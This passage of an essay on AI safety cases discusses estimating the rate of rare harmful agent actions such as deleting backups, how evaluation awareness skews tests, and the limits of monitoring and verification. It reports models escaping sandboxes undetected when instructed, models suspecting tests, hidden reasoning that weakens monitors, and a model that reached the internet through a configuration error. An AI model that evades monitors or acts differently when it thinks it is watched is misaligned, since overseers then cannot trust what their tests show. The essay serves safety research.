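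Their own method moves towards the rare event through a series of levels. With $s$ as a score that measures closeness to the event, and thresholds $L_0<L_1<\dots<L_K$ that start at minus infinity and end at the event itself,

$$\Pr(s\ge L_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1})$$

At each level, the algorithm keeps the activation vectors that reach the threshold, copies them and moves the copies slightly at random. Each factor is conditional on having passed the earlier levels, so the product is exact without assuming independence. The remaining error comes mainly from the starting distribution of activations, which Parulekar and Liu have to approximate.

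Their method was usually more accurate than the older one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, although the two were almost tied on the two-layer model. The older method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Wu and Hilton's measure of error already penalizes underestimates more. If $r$ is the true probability divided by the estimate, the penalty is $r-\ln r-1$. An estimate 50 times too low gets a penalty of about 45, while one 50 times too high gets about 3. This suits safety claims, where an underestimate could lead a company to release a dangerous system.

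### When actual use differs from the tests

These estimates assume a particular mix of inputs. If the mix in use is within a total variation distance $\delta$ of the test mix, and the language model and its tools are unchanged, no probability changes by more than $\delta$. This bound is enough for a claim about common events but nearly useless for rare ones. Suppose one kind of prompt always leads to deletion and makes up one in a million test prompts. If its share rises to one in a hundred in use, $\delta$ is only about 0.01, but deletions from this kind of prompt are 10,000 times as common.

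For rare events, a more useful condition limits how much more common any prompt can be in use than in testing. If no prompt is more than $K$ times as likely in use, the deletion rate is at most $K$ times the test rate. The company might be able to justify $K=10$ for its own employees, but it can't justify any limit for an attacker who has found a prompt that causes deletions and sends it repeatedly.

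The four incidents that Anthropic investigated show how much a rate depends on the choice of conditions. Four cases in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million. But all four came from cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Among the 141,000 transcripts in the first scan, the rate was one in 47,000, roughly 2,500 times higher. The lower rate would badly mislead someone about to run another test of the same kind.

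The language model itself may also change, and a coarse model based on written reasoning could fit one version well but miss much of what its successor does. Earlier language models did most of their difficult reasoning in writing, so a researcher could build coarse states from their sentences. A Chinese news report on AISI's tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives figures that suggest this method is becoming less reliable. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

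The company can watch for such changes by comparing the labels and transitions in actual use with those in the tests, and withdraw the claim if they diverge. The claim then depends on a good monitor. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitors rely on are weakening.

In one of AISI's experiments, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to limit what a program can do. A monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. According to 凤凰网, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off refused in 64% of runs. Of the attempts it made in the weakest sandbox, 45% succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. Because the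 models were told to escape, these figures measure how well the monitor works, not how often a model would try to escape by itself.

### When the language model recognises a test

Even if the test prompts closely match actual use, the language model may behave differently because it suspects a test. AISI found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

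Suppose the company runs 10,000 tests and sees no deletions. The usual calculation puts the deletion rate below 3 in 10,000. But if the language model suspected a test in 96% of the runs, and is more careful when it does, only the other 400 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. For those runs, the same calculation gives a limit of 3 in 400, or 0.75%, which is 25 times higher. Even that limit may be too low, because the model can suspect a test without writing it down.

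A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing what it does. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses more direct evidence on whether its behavior changes. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine the internal activity behind each transcript in an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge then scored how strongly awareness of being tested was connected to the model's choices. In 43% of transcripts, the score was high enough to indicate that this awareness had shaped a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%.

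cheema objects that these figures give neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model might be more careful when it suspects a test, or it might take more risks because it thinks that nobody real can get hurt. Mythos 5's attack during AISI's test may be an example of the latter. A company would need separate rates of harm for runs with and without the suspicion. In a coarse model, it could split each state in two, such as "planning, suspects a test" and "planning, doesn't suspect a test", and compare their transitions.

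If researchers can find the activations that represent the suspicion, they could reduce them and see whether the language model then behaves worse. As with other interventions, the altered activations might never occur in normal use, so a good result would be only partial evidence.

The company could also rely more on records of actual use, where most of the situations are real. Harmful behaviour in a test should still count against the model. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated, since a model can mistake a real situation for a simulated one. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

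### Methods that give guarantees

To show that a harm never happens, a researcher needs an argument that covers every permitted input, which sampling can't provide. Formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove properties of programs and machines, often relies on a sound abstraction for this. This is a simplified model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If the simplified model can't reach the harmful state, neither can the real system.

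A Markov state model averages over the members of each group, whereas a sound abstraction has to keep every possibility and tends to include some that can't occur. For example, if a program calculates the range of $x-x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 by treating the two terms separately, it gets −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. In a network with many layers, such ranges can grow until they no longer rule anything out.

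Bian and Abate's method lies between the two. It groups states but guarantees a limit on the error in every predicted probability. They test it on a made-up weather system in which rain depends on humidity, a continuous quantity. After dividing humidity into 1,000 slices, they calculate a 36.54% chance of two rainy days in a row within the next three days. The method guarantees that this is within 0.3 percentage points of the exact answer, which is 36.58%.

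This works well because the system has only two variables and a known rule. A language model has thousands of activations at every layer, and dividing just 20 of them into 1,000 slices each would produce $10^{60}$ groups.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations of how a network works to shorten proofs of its accuracy. They trained small transformers with a single attention layer to pick the largest of a few numbers. Checking every input would prove exactly how accurate such a network is, but the number of inputs grows quickly with the length of the list. An explanation of how the network finds the largest number lets a proof cover many inputs at once.

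"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave tighter lower bounds on its accuracy. The main obstacle was that each part of a network makes small errors with no obvious pattern. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, so the guaranteed accuracy falls as they add up. The bound $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is pessimistic for a similar reason.

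In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer that combine the elements of a mathematical group. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, about three times faster than by checking every input. Verification programs that don't need an explanation can handle larger networks. For example, α,β-CROWN works on image classifiers with millions of parameters, and is usually used to prove that small changes to a picture won't change its classification. Large language models have billions of parameters, and "deletes the backups" is much harder to define precisely than a change in classification.

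### How safety cases use interpretability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form. Its argument about models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings consists of eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that harm from known misbehaviour should be low, and that the company's safeguards are likely to prevent some kinds of catastrophe.

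None of the eight is a claim that Anthropic can explain how the models work. The report argues that severe unknown problems are very unlikely, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, examination of the actual training processes and assessment of the finished models. It states its conclusions in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" instead of calculated probabilities. Its stated limitations include that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their behaviour may change suddenly as they get larger.

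Interpretability has a supporting role in this kind of argument. In the audit that cheema describes, investigators used it to check whether the model's awareness of being tested had affected the results. Interpretability tools are useful here even without a complete or closed description of the network, because they only have to detect one relevant state.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has deliberately moved in this direction. The team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more attention to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and finding the causes of specific incidents. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already uses some of these tools to monitor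 its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly.

Evidence from inside the network may also become less reliable. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) and examined five sources of evidence about AI systems, including internal activations. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act to preserve them.

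A coarse model could still strengthen a safety case of this kind by supporting the claim that harm from a known problem is low. It would predict a rate, and the company would state a tolerance and compare the prediction with new runs. The company would have to present the five premises as separate claims, with evidence for each, because a good result on one can't make up for the failure of another.

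### Matching the claim to the evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a validated coarse model can add |
|---|---|---|
| **Average frequency:** fewer than one ordinary run in a thousand deletes the backups | At least 3,000 complete runs with no deletions, on realistic prompts, and evidence that suspecting a test doesn't change the result | Little for the overall rate, but it can show which steps lead to harm |
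| **Rare event:** at most one run in ten million deletes the backups | Estimates for each step that take the earlier steps into account, and a reason why harm can't skip those steps | An estimate from thousands of short runs instead of tens of millions of complete ones |
| **"Never":** no permitted run deletes the backups | A proof that covers every permitted input, or a barrier outside the network | A possible starting point for a proof |
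| **New conditions:** the language model still won't delete the backups after further training or with a new tool | New tests and interventions under those conditions, or a justified limit on how far the inputs can change | Predictions that the company can check against the first new runs |

For a "never" claim, a barrier outside the network is usually more practical. If the language model's account has no permission to delete the backups, the company can base its claim on the computer's access controls without predicting what the language model will try to do. The company still has to test those controls, including whether the language model could get another account's password. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, the lack of an internet connection was supposed to be such a barrier, but a configuration error had allowed a connection.
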